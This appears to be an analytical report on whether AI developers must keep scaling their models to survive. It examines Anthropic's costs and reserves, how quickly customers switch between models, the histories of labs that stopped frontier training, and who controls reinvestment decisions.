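| Fall in revenue each quarter | Time to a loss if it cuts prices and keeps its customers | Time to a loss if customers leave |
|---|---|---|
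| 5%, the upper estimate for Anthropic's own recent price cuts | 3 years | 4 years |
| 20%, like the November cut in flagship prices | 9 months | 1 year |
| 47%, the average fall in the price of a given score | 3 months | 4 months |

Anthropic lasts longer if customers leave because it no longer has to pay to serve them.

The 5% rate is surely too slow, since Anthropic was releasing new models while it made those cuts. The 47% rate is probably too fast, because not every customer looks for the cheapest equivalent. About nine months to a year seems a fair guess. That also fits Epoch AI's finding that the best free models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier.

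If Anthropic still had to pay for the research compute, it would start losing money far sooner, in about five weeks at 20% a quarter.

### Customers after GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

Events in autumn 2026 give some idea of how quickly customers switch between AI developers. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Just over two weeks later, Astra had about 13% of business spending on AI by OpenRouter's count, against 8% for Anthropic's Fable models, according to 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026). Anthropic's share of the text processed by the two companies fell from more than half between January and June to about 35% in the first week of September.

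OpenAI's lead didn't last. GPT-6 Astra had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general intelligence test at 40% of the cost per task. But 19 days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 at 40% of its price, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). By its fourth week, Opus 5.5 accounted for 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter. In October, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

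OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it disappointed many of its first users. Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur and investor who had tested it early, found it almost unusable for really complex work. The developer Theo Browne published a long letter to OpenAI about why he hated the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it very smart but conceded that the company had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. On one test of coding agents, the model only matched its predecessor.

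GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter in the week to 3 December, according to figures from the tracking site 06.ai cited in a 虎嗅网 article. GPT-6 Astra had taken 23.9% the same number of days after its release. The article's summary presents this as a fall in OpenAI's share of API spending, meaning what developers pay to connect their software to models. But each figure covers one model on one platform, so neither includes customers who stayed with an older or cheaper OpenAI model. The 23.9% also refers to roughly the same date in September as OpenRouter's 13%, so the share depends heavily on who measures it and how.

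The comparison still suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra sold much worse than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 20% lower price explains only a little of the difference.

Developers on OpenRouter can switch models very easily, however, and OpenAI's total revenue moved much less. Its annualized revenue stopped growing in October and November but didn't fall. People familiar with its business blamed the lack of growth partly on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, and a monthly subscriber has less reason to compare models every week than a developer with a large bill.

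Anthropic had a similar experience a few months earlier. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter as a rough patch for the practical quality of its models compared with its rivals' models, yet its revenue grew by 47%. Its annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October.

So a lab can fall somewhat behind for a few months and keep its revenue, at least while total demand is growing fast. This suggests that training to keep customers doesn't have to put a lab in first place. It is weaker evidence about a lab that stops training, since both companies kept releasing models. Businesses also often choose a model that is good enough. 机器之心 reports that when Anthropic launched its expensive Fable 5, its share of business spending stalled at around 11% because many companies preferred the cheaper Opus 5.

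### Profitable models in a company that loses money

If models lose their value within a year, a lab has little time to recover what it spent on them. Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that each model can still pay for itself while the company's losses grow. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the following year, but by then the company is spending $1 billion on the next model.

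| $ billion | Revenue from last year's model | Training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Year 2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Year 3 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Year 4, if training costs stop rising | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Every model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses money while each new model costs ten times as much as the last. Once the cost levels off at $10 billion, the company makes $10 billion a year for as long as each model brings in $20 billion. On this reading, the losses come from expansion, and a lab that stayed the same size would not have them.

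The last row assumes that customers will still pay $20 billion for a model that cost $10 billion to train. They might if every lab stopped at $10 billion. But if a rival trained a $100 billion model, the $10 billion model might bring in much less, and part of the tenfold increase in training spending would have been needed just to keep customers. The example leaves out rivals, so it can't show how large that part is.

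*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026) adds that the argument depends on customers paying enough for each improvement. A developer might never recover its huge investment in a disappointing model, and free models shorten the time it can charge a premium for an expensive one.

The example also leaves out the cost of serving customers. If that takes 70 cents of each dollar of revenue, $200 million of revenue leaves only $60 million to cover $100 million of training. A model that brings in twice its training cost can break even only if serving customers takes no more than 50% of revenue.

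*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. The estimate covers all of OpenAI's products, because the company doesn't publish figures for single models. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of about 30 per cent. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch.

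At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion from gross profit, but its tenure lasted four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out very quickly.

They admit that the choice of four months is arbitrary. Some of the $5 billion will have paid for failed experiments, and some for ideas that will also improve later models. The $4 billion also needs qualifying, because 40% to 50% of OpenAI's compute for serving users went to people who pay nothing. Free users are partly a way to win paying ones, so much of that spending is for growth. Without that spending, OpenAI's gross profit would have been roughly $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion.

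The same method gives a very different result when applied to Anthropic's 2026 accounts. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion and, if serving customers took a third of compute, gross profit was about $9.7 billion. Anthropic had spent about $2.2 billion on research compute the quarter before. Even with all of that quarter's non-compute costs added, the total was about $5.3 billion. Gross profit therefore easily covered the previous quarter's research, so GPT-5's result wasn't typical of what followed.

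This method makes a fast-growing company's finances look better, because it compares later, larger revenue with an earlier, smaller budget. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between those two quarters. A lab of constant size would have to use each year's revenue to pay for the training needed that year to keep its customers, so its survival would depend largely on the cost of each new model.

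### Better models on the same budget

A lab that must keep improving its models doesn't necessarily have to make each training run larger, though critics and defenders of the labs often treat the two needs as one. For example, Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model.

The saving came from improvements in post-training, which refines a model's behaviour after pre-training has taught it to predict large amounts of text. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost roughly $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. New techniques for teaching models to reason got much more performance out of the same $2 million of post-training, so $20 million of pre-training was enough to match GPT-4.5's performance. But OpenAI may not have saved money overall, because it needed more compute for the experiments around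 the training run. Epoch AI also doubted that GPT-6 would repeat the reduction.

Methods improve steadily as well as in such jumps. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. The lowest is a halving every eight months, the middle one is about a threefold fall each year, and the highest is Amodei's guess of a fourfold fall each year. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI.

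A lab with a fixed budget therefore gets about 3 × 1.3, or 3.9, times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) each year as the year before. Its models would keep improving, and it would keep pace indefinitely with rivals that also held their budgets constant.

But its rivals are spending more. If their training budgets triple each year, in line with OpenAI's total spending on compute, their effective compute rises by 3 × 3.9, or about 12-fold. The lab with the fixed budget would be about five months behind after one year and eleven months behind after two. If budgets quadrupled, as Anthropic's total spending has, it would be six months behind after one year and a year behind after two. By then it would be about level with the free models that run on a consumer chip, if those models still lagged the frontier by a year.

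Constant spending thus gives a lab about two years before free models catch up, compared with a year or less if it stops training. This estimate assumes that new methods spread quickly to every lab and that capability depends only on effective compute. The lab could extend this time by building products that customers find hard to leave. Epoch AI mentions better integration with customers' other software as an alternative to better models, and Sevilla and colleagues point to niches such as Anthropic's focus on coding.

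Frontier models have also improved faster since labs began training models to reason. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. For scale, OpenAI's o3 scored about 10 points more than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. A lab that missed a change of method like this would fall behind no matter how much it spent on compute.

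### The case for larger runs

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it says new methods and data also matter. More compute and better methods usually work together. A lab that finds a way to train the same model for a third of the price can save the money, or it can spend as much as before and get a better model. If it saves the money while its rivals spend theirs on better models, its own model will be no better than before. It will also find fewer new methods if it has less compute for experiments.

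Larger labs can also spread the cost of training over more revenue, an advantage that grows if the best models attract the customers who spend most. The heaviest 5% of business users of Anthropic's coding assistant spend about 20 times as much as the average business user who doesn't use it, 虎嗅网 reports. About 1,900 customers each brought the company more than $1 million in the year to September.

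If a few labs end up with most of this revenue, paying for a larger run may be how a lab gets into a very profitable business. Sevilla and colleagues note that companies in markets with few sellers often make high profits because customers have little choice, and that a lab could pull ahead with more compute. So far, though, none of the leaders has kept its advantage for long. GPT-6 Astra succeeded and then lost ground to Opus 5.5 within about seven weeks. High profits for the winners also compel labs to expand only if those outside that group can't survive as cheaper suppliers or specialists.

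The argument that comes closest to showing that labs must grow to survive concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making such AI the core of its plan for keeping up with rivals. Suppose a rival's AI doubled the speed at which it found better training methods, and the rival kept those methods secret. Its training would become nine times more efficient each year instead of three times, and every other lab would have to triple its training budget each year to match the gain. Money spent on developing such AI first would look like expansion in the accounts, but a lab might need to spend it to keep its current customers.

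OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at customer prices, up 62% from September. The top 10% of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI's actual cost is lower because customer prices include its margin. But if rivals use agents in the same way, some of this spending should count as the cost of keeping customers.

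OpenAI's active experimenters were each running 1.68 times as many experiments as in the previous year's baseline, which is a useful increase but far from runaway progress. More experiments also don't guarantee better models, as the reception of GPT-6.2 suggests. A smaller lab could get some of the same speedup by paying to use a leading lab's model for its own research, unless the leader refused to sell it. The argument for expanding quickly could become very strong if AI takes over most research, but these figures don't yet show that a lab which expands more slowly will fail.

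### The cost of following at a distance

Since customers tolerate some delay, a lab could try to stay a fixed distance behind the leaders. This would be much cheaper than leading, because the lab could use newer chips and better methods than the leaders had when they reached the same level. If the leaders' budgets triple each year, their effective compute rises 11.7-fold, so a lab six months behind needs to spend only 1/√11.7, or 29%, of what they spend now. A lab a year behind needs to spend 1/11.7, or about 9%.

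The follower's budget would still have to grow as fast as the leaders' budgets. In the next table, the leaders' research compute is $6.6 billion a quarter, two thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter compute. The follower has the same revenue and other costs as Anthropic, which leaves it $8 billion a quarter for upkeep.

| Growth in leaders' budgets | Follower six months behind | Follower one year behind |
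|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | Spends 29% as much; makes a loss after 1.3 years | Spends 9% as much; makes a loss after 2.4 years |
| 70% a year | Spends 39% as much; makes a loss after 2.1 years | Spends 15% as much; makes a loss after 3.9 years |
| None | Spends 51% as much; no loss | Spends 26% as much; no loss |

These times are generous, because a follower would probably have to charge less than the leaders and would earn less than Anthropic. But a lab with Anthropic's reserve of about $211 billion could pay for about two more years of losses if budgets tripled, unless its compute contracts used up the money first.

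The training needed to keep customers may therefore cost well under half of what a leading lab now spends on research, in which case Anthropic's profit would look healthy if it stayed the same size. But if rivals' budgets keep tripling, a lab with steady revenue can't pay for that training for more than a few years. Whether a lab must grow then depends on how long budgets can keep rising at that rate.

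### Limits on the race

Labs can't add chips and data centres as fast as they can plan to spend on them. Epoch AI estimates that a lab can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Once orders reach $300 billion, chipmakers would need new factories, which take four to five years to build. Every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, so a lab that might otherwise have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 would get it around 2035.

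Investors would also want to see what one expansion earned before paying for the next, and longer lead times would delay that evidence. Epoch AI therefore expected growth to slow soon, but it hasn't yet. The estimate started from OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, and the company's spending has since grown faster than that. Builders can also sometimes finish sooner than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

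The labs' share of the world's AI chips sets a firmer limit on their growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

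To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The large cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, so the middle row of the table may be closer to what the labs would face.

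Such a slowdown would help a lab that wanted to stay the same size, because its rivals would have to slow down as well. But five years is longer than the follower in the top row could last, even with Anthropic's reserve. A chip shortage may also make the race more expensive before it ends it. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much, and a smaller lab has to pay the higher price too. Investors could end the race before the chip supply does if they decided the larger runs weren't earning enough.

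## Comparing developers that stopped scaling with those that continued

So far, this report has used estimates of upkeep to judge whether a lab could stay the same size. The last of the four tests checks that judgment against the histories of several developers that gave up frontier training or never joined the most expensive part of the race. If labs must grow to survive, most of those that stopped should have failed by now because they stopped.

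### Three exits in 2024

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped scaling within five months of each other. In each case, a larger company paid to license the developer's technology and hired its leaders.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 for a chatbot called Pi, which earned very little. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and paid the company about $650 million. Inflection then turned to selling AI software to businesses. Adept, which was building AI agents to operate office software, lost its chief executive to Amazon in June 2024. Adept said at the time that its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money for models.

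Both companies seem to have stopped because they couldn't see how to pay for the next models. This is weak evidence that developers must grow to survive, because neither company had much of a business to maintain at a constant size. With almost no revenue, they would have lost money even on a small upkeep budget, as would any start-up without customers.

Character.AI, which had millions of users talking to invented characters, is a better test. In August 2024 its founders and part of its research team left for Google, which also took a non-exclusive licence to its language models, according to Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*. The deal was worth $2.7 billion. The interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that Character.AI had mostly given up competing with richer companies at training language models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai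 quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. It kept its chatbot service and planned to rely more on models trained by others.

A year later, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that the company was discussing a sale with potential buyers. On 12 October 2026, 26 months after the Google deal, it filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports winning bids of just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together they equal about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation of $1 billion. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, the service will continue under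 a new owner.

The timing of Character.AI's bankruptcy fits "grow or die" well, but its causes fit less well. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In its court application, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it listed high costs first and added that AI entertainment had proved "costly to develop and grow".

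Lawsuits probably don't fully explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems, and that making the product worse to save money hadn't helped. But frontier training can't have been the expense that bankrupted the company, since it had stopped doing that two years earlier. If its users cost more to serve than they paid, more users would only have increased the loss. If users left because the cheaper models were poor, Character.AI would be a much better example of a company too small to afford what its customers wanted.

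### Selling something narrower

Midjourney makes models that generate images and, since 2025, video. It has never tried to build the most capable general model. Its founder, David Holz, said in 2022 that it was already profitable, and in August 2025 that it still had no investors. Midjourney is the clearest case of a model developer covering its costs from its own revenue. But it isn't an example of a company that stopped growing, because its sales rose quickly in its first years.

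Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models that businesses and governments can run on their own computers. These customers care about security and local control as well as capability, so a model somewhat behind the best may be good enough. Cohere also offers smaller models for search, translation and transcription. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, reached $240 million in 2026, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).

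In September Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer that had switched from frontier models to software that helps organisations integrate AI. Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was less than €1 million, so it relied on its backers' money rather than its customers' to survive after the switch. The merged company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Regulators still have to approve the deal.

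Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed to merge in a deal reported at $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*), about 83 times Cohere's recurring revenue. Investors would not pay that much unless they expected the company to grow. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, plans to invest €500 million, and a consortium backed by the Canadian government might add $3 billion (ServerNews, 2026, *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии*). Cohere has therefore avoided the most expensive part of the scaling race without giving up growth, and some of its support comes from governments and companies that want an alternative to American suppliers.

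### Funders who can wait

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, which paid for its research through 2025. DeepSeek gives its models away and charges very low prices for access to them. In January 2025 its R1 model came close to the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek did not need to sell much to achieve this, because High-Flyer's income came from trading.

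Safe Superintelligence went further and sold nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. Sutskever argued later that year that larger labs' advantage in research spending is smaller than it seems, because they spend much of their compute on serving customers and much of their payroll on product engineers and sales staff.

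That argument looks weak given Anthropic's 2026 accounts. Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on research compute in six months, on top of the cost of serving its customers. That is twice the total Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025. Safe Superintelligence has no customers to lose, but it could run out of money. Its survival so far is evidence of its investors' patience, but it is little evidence of whether a commercial lab could stop scaling.

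### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they publish accounts. The next table combines figures from Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Zhipu's figures are converted at about 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

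| First half of 2026, $ million | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 141.9 | 116.6 |
| Revenue minus the cost of serving customers | 37.4 | 20.8 |
| Sales, administration and other costs, less other income | −39.7 | −50.3 |
| **Result before research** | **−2.3** | **−29.5** |
| Research and development | −317.1 | −296.9 |
| **Operating result** | **−319.4** | **−326.3** |

Both companies would have lost money even without any research, so their profit at constant size was negative no matter how little they had to spend on upkeep. This makes them very different from Anthropic.

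Growth could in principle fix this, because each company's customers pay more than they cost to serve. If that margin and all other costs stayed the same, Zhipu would break even at 9.5 times its present revenue and MiniMax at about 17 times. Zhipu's revenue rose fivefold in a year and MiniMax's nearly fourfold, so these multiples are more plausible than they first appear.

Research budgets are rising too, by 34% in a year at Zhipu and 139% at MiniMax. If revenue and research spending both kept growing at last year's rates, Zhipu would break even in about 20 months. MiniMax would take about five and a half years and would by then need revenue of more than $400 billion a year, so something would have to change before then, most likely its research budget.

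Growth hasn't been the only way to improve margins. Zhipu roughly doubled its average price for model access in 2026 and reports that its cost per unit of text fell by 80%. Its margin on cloud services rose from about zero to 25% in a year. Rivals such as Alibaba and ByteDance were cutting prices at the time, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

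Zhipu also improved a model without making it bigger. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and the company says the only difference was a month of additional post-training. On Zhipu's own coding test, the rate of completed tasks rose by more than half. That suggests upkeep can be fairly cheap for a while. But Zhipu thinks this kind of improvement has a limit, and it is preparing a larger base model.

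Neither company paid a dividend, and both sold new shares in July. At the end of June, Zhipu had about $670 million in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover roughly a year of operating losses. Two weeks later it raised about $4 billion, giving it enough for more than seven years. MiniMax raised enough to cover about five years of losses, up from two, but part of the new money came from bonds due in 2027. MiniMax must repay these bonds unless holders exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, 25% more than investors had just paid per share.

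In June 2026 Zhipu came close to meeting the definition of a growth compulsion. It would have lost money at constant size, it had enough reserves for a year, and investors had little reason to fund it except the hope of growth. By mid-July it could have stayed the same size for years before failing, though it would still have needed to stop losing money eventually.

Zhipu spent about 5% as much on research as Anthropic spent on research compute in the same six months, yet Zhipu reports that one of its models beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a cybersecurity test. A single test is weak evidence of overall capability, but the result is consistent with the estimate that a lab could follow a year behind the leaders while spending about 9% as much.

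Mistral, in Paris, also competes with far less money than the American leaders. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, describe a shift in its strategy towards data centres. Renting out computers would make Mistral less dependent on having the best model, but it requires a lot of capital, so Mistral is a poor example of a lab that has chosen to stay at its current size.

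### What "die" can fairly include

The eleven independent developers have had very different outcomes. The table gives a date for each developer whose latest position is from before September 2026.

| Developer | Frontier training | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Stopped in 2024 | Bankrupt; sale awaiting court approval |
| Inflection | Stopped in 2024 | Left the frontier; selling to businesses (2024) |
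| Adept | Stopped in 2024 | Left the frontier; lost its chief executive to Amazon (2024) |
| Aleph Alpha | Stopped in 2024 | Left the frontier; merging into Cohere |
| Cohere | Limited to models for organisations | Growing; merging with Aleph Alpha |
| Midjourney | Never trained general models | Independent and without investors (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Continued | Close to the frontier (2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Continued | Doing research, with no product (2025) |
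| Mistral | Continued with less capital | Independent; newly funded |
| Zhipu | Continued with less capital | Loss-making; newly funded |
| MiniMax | Continued with less capital | Loss-making; newly funded |

Bankruptcy clearly counts as dying, even if the service survives under another owner, because the company could no longer pay its bills. A sale should count only if the company would otherwise have run out of money. By that standard, the deals at Inflection and Adept are borderline. Both companies kept operating, and Inflection had raised a very large sum less than a year earlier, but each gave up most of what its investors had paid for. The merger of Aleph Alpha and Cohere doesn't count for Cohere, but it might for Aleph Alpha if Schwarz Group would have stopped supporting it as a separate company.

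A Marxist could reasonably object that this standard is too narrow. Marx expected larger capitals to absorb smaller ones, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google did hire the most valuable people at three of these companies. If losing independence counts as failing to survive, small developers seem to have done much worse. But then the claim is about which firms end up controlling the industry, and a small firm can fail to gain control while still being able to pay its bills.

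Leaving the frontier shouldn't count as failing to survive. The frontier moves every few months, so a lab that stops improving its models leaves it by definition, even if the lab goes on to become comfortably profitable doing something else.

### Who stops, and who gets to continue

Character.AI is the only one of the eleven developers known to have gone bankrupt, and it is one of the four that stopped scaling. That could easily be chance. If exactly one of the eleven failed for reasons unrelated to training, the chance of it being one of those four would be 4 in 11, or about 36%.

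Weak companies are more likely to stop scaling and more likely to fail, so some of those that stopped would have failed even if stopping did no harm. Inflection, Adept and Aleph Alpha had little revenue when they stopped, and Character.AI's managers already doubted that they could compete with richer rivals. Stopping might even have kept these companies in business longer. Character.AI lasted 26 months after its exit, and it might have lasted less time if it had kept paying for frontier training.

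The companies that continued scaling are a biased sample for a different reason. Most could keep training because investors funded them, often within the past few months, and the investors chose them for their growth prospects. Their survival is therefore partly a result of that funding. If investment fell, several could go bankrupt while still expanding.

The most useful case would be a lab with Anthropic's margins that decided to stay the same size, and none of these companies is very similar to that. The four that stopped scaling lacked the profits, and Midjourney, which had them, kept growing. These histories are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that every developer must keep scaling than evidence of what would happen to a leading lab that stopped growing.

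Some survivors also depend on training that others pay for. Character.AI planned to use outside models after it stopped building its own. Labs can also train on the outputs of a better model, which is known as distillation. Rike and Buchanan report that the US government has accused China of doing this to American labs on a mass scale, which China denies. A lab that can rely on others' progress can survive a halt to its own frontier training, but only while somebody else continues. This dependence is less of a problem if the whole industry halts, because the rivals' models that made upkeep necessary would stop improving too.

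### Labs with a parent to pay the bills

The labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX can't be used to test whether developers must grow to survive, because those companies can cover the labs' losses. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a net profit of $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made $62 billion. SpaceX has less to spare, but it has income from rockets and satellites.

A lab's own solvency therefore can't explain why these companies keep scaling. They might be defending their older businesses. If people asked chatbots instead of searching the web, Google could lose much of its advertising revenue, which would threaten the parent company even though the lab itself was safe. But that is a reason to have a good model, which a company can also get from someone else. Apple, which is as rich as either of them, agreed in January 2026 to base its own AI features on Google's models.

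SpaceX has an even clearer alternative to training its own models, which is renting out its computers. Anthropic and Google had committed about $26 billion between them by June 2026, and the developer Reflection AI pays $150 million a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). While demand for computing stays this high, SpaceX could probably rent out the computers it uses for Grok as well. It would then earn money from the AI race without having to win it, so continuing to train Grok looks much more like a choice than a condition of survival.

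## Establishing who decides that profits are reinvested

Anthropic has no parent company to cover its losses, but its share offering in November 2026 left it with enough cash to make its own choices. The third test is whether the owners could take money out without causing the company to fail. If they could, the next step is to find out who chose to keep it in.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received about $91.6 billion from the offering and had sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. These sales bring its reserve to about $250 billion before fees, up from the $211 billion assumed earlier. If revenue and costs stay constant, it could now pay the full bill until about November 2030 and would be about $12 billion short by the end of that year, instead of $50 billion.

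| Compute that Anthropic pays for | Reserve used, $ billion | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable part, spread over seven years | 128 | About $17 billion a year |
| Non-cancellable part, spread over five years | 218 | About $6 billion a year |
| Everything ordered, to the end of 2030 | 261 | Nothing |

Anthropic could probably pay its owners something if it cut its orders to the minimum and its revenue held steady. If revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, the $17 billion would shrink to about $4 billion, and the $6 billion would disappear. If Anthropic takes all the capacity it has ordered, it needs the whole reserve, but only because it has already committed the money to expansion.

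Anthropic's accumulated deficit probably wouldn't prevent it from paying a dividend. Delaware, where it is incorporated, lets a company pay dividends out of the surplus of its assets over its debts and nominal capital, and money raised from shareholders counts towards that surplus.

### What Anthropic's leaders can refuse

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus not to expect dividends soon. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) infers from this that every dollar of revenue will go into growth, but a company can also hold its money in reserve. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, has paid no dividend since 1967 and has built up a huge cash reserve.

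In an American company, the directors decide whether to pay a dividend, and if they do nothing, the company keeps the money. Shareholders have occasionally won a dividend in court. In 1919, Michigan's supreme court ordered Ford Motor to pay about $19 million after Henry Ford had held back profits to expand the business and cut prices, but the court let the expansion go ahead.

A similar lawsuit against Anthropic would be harder to win, because its directors must weigh the public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that the directors had a duty to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken their doubts about him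 into account. Anthropic's directors could likewise refuse a demand for dividends or for faster growth. But their legal status doesn't determine which they should refuse, and they could cite humanity's benefit as a reason to speed up or slow down.

The founders' votes protect those directors from angry shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so they can defeat a hostile bid or a campaign to replace the directors they elect. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that buyers of the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The special share pays nothing. The founders' financial stake comes from about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up a little under a tenth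 of the company.

The founders' control has limits. If most of them can't agree, the special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, which would give outside investors significant influence. The share also lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders can't choose the whole board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the nominee. The trust therefore has a majority only if the founders accept its candidate. It can remove the directors it elected if they put growth ahead of the mission, but it can't run the company. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

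Outside shareholders thus have almost no power to make Anthropic pay a dividend or expand. The founders, the directors and, to a lesser extent, the trustees are responsible for both decisions. They may not be free to choose, however, since competition might force the same decision on anyone in their positions.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the parent became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that on safety and security matters the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

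In practice the foundation may be less independent than the trust. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, and the foundation gains financially when the company's shares rise. The restructuring replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares, so investors now have more to gain from growth. OpenAI has the same legal status as Anthropic, and also has a nonprofit that can replace its entire board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* calls Anthropic's legal status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, which seems doubtful as a description of their legal powers.

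The power to refuse dividends matters little at OpenAI for now, because the company has no profit to pay out. Its investors can't dismiss the directors, but they can decline to put in more money. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 without settling on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would let it seek money from more investors.

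### Pressures that remain under founder control

Founders who can't be outvoted may still need outside financing. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the labs to take in hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027. He expected the industry to invest about $2 trillion in chips, data centres and power that year, so others would have to finance the difference.

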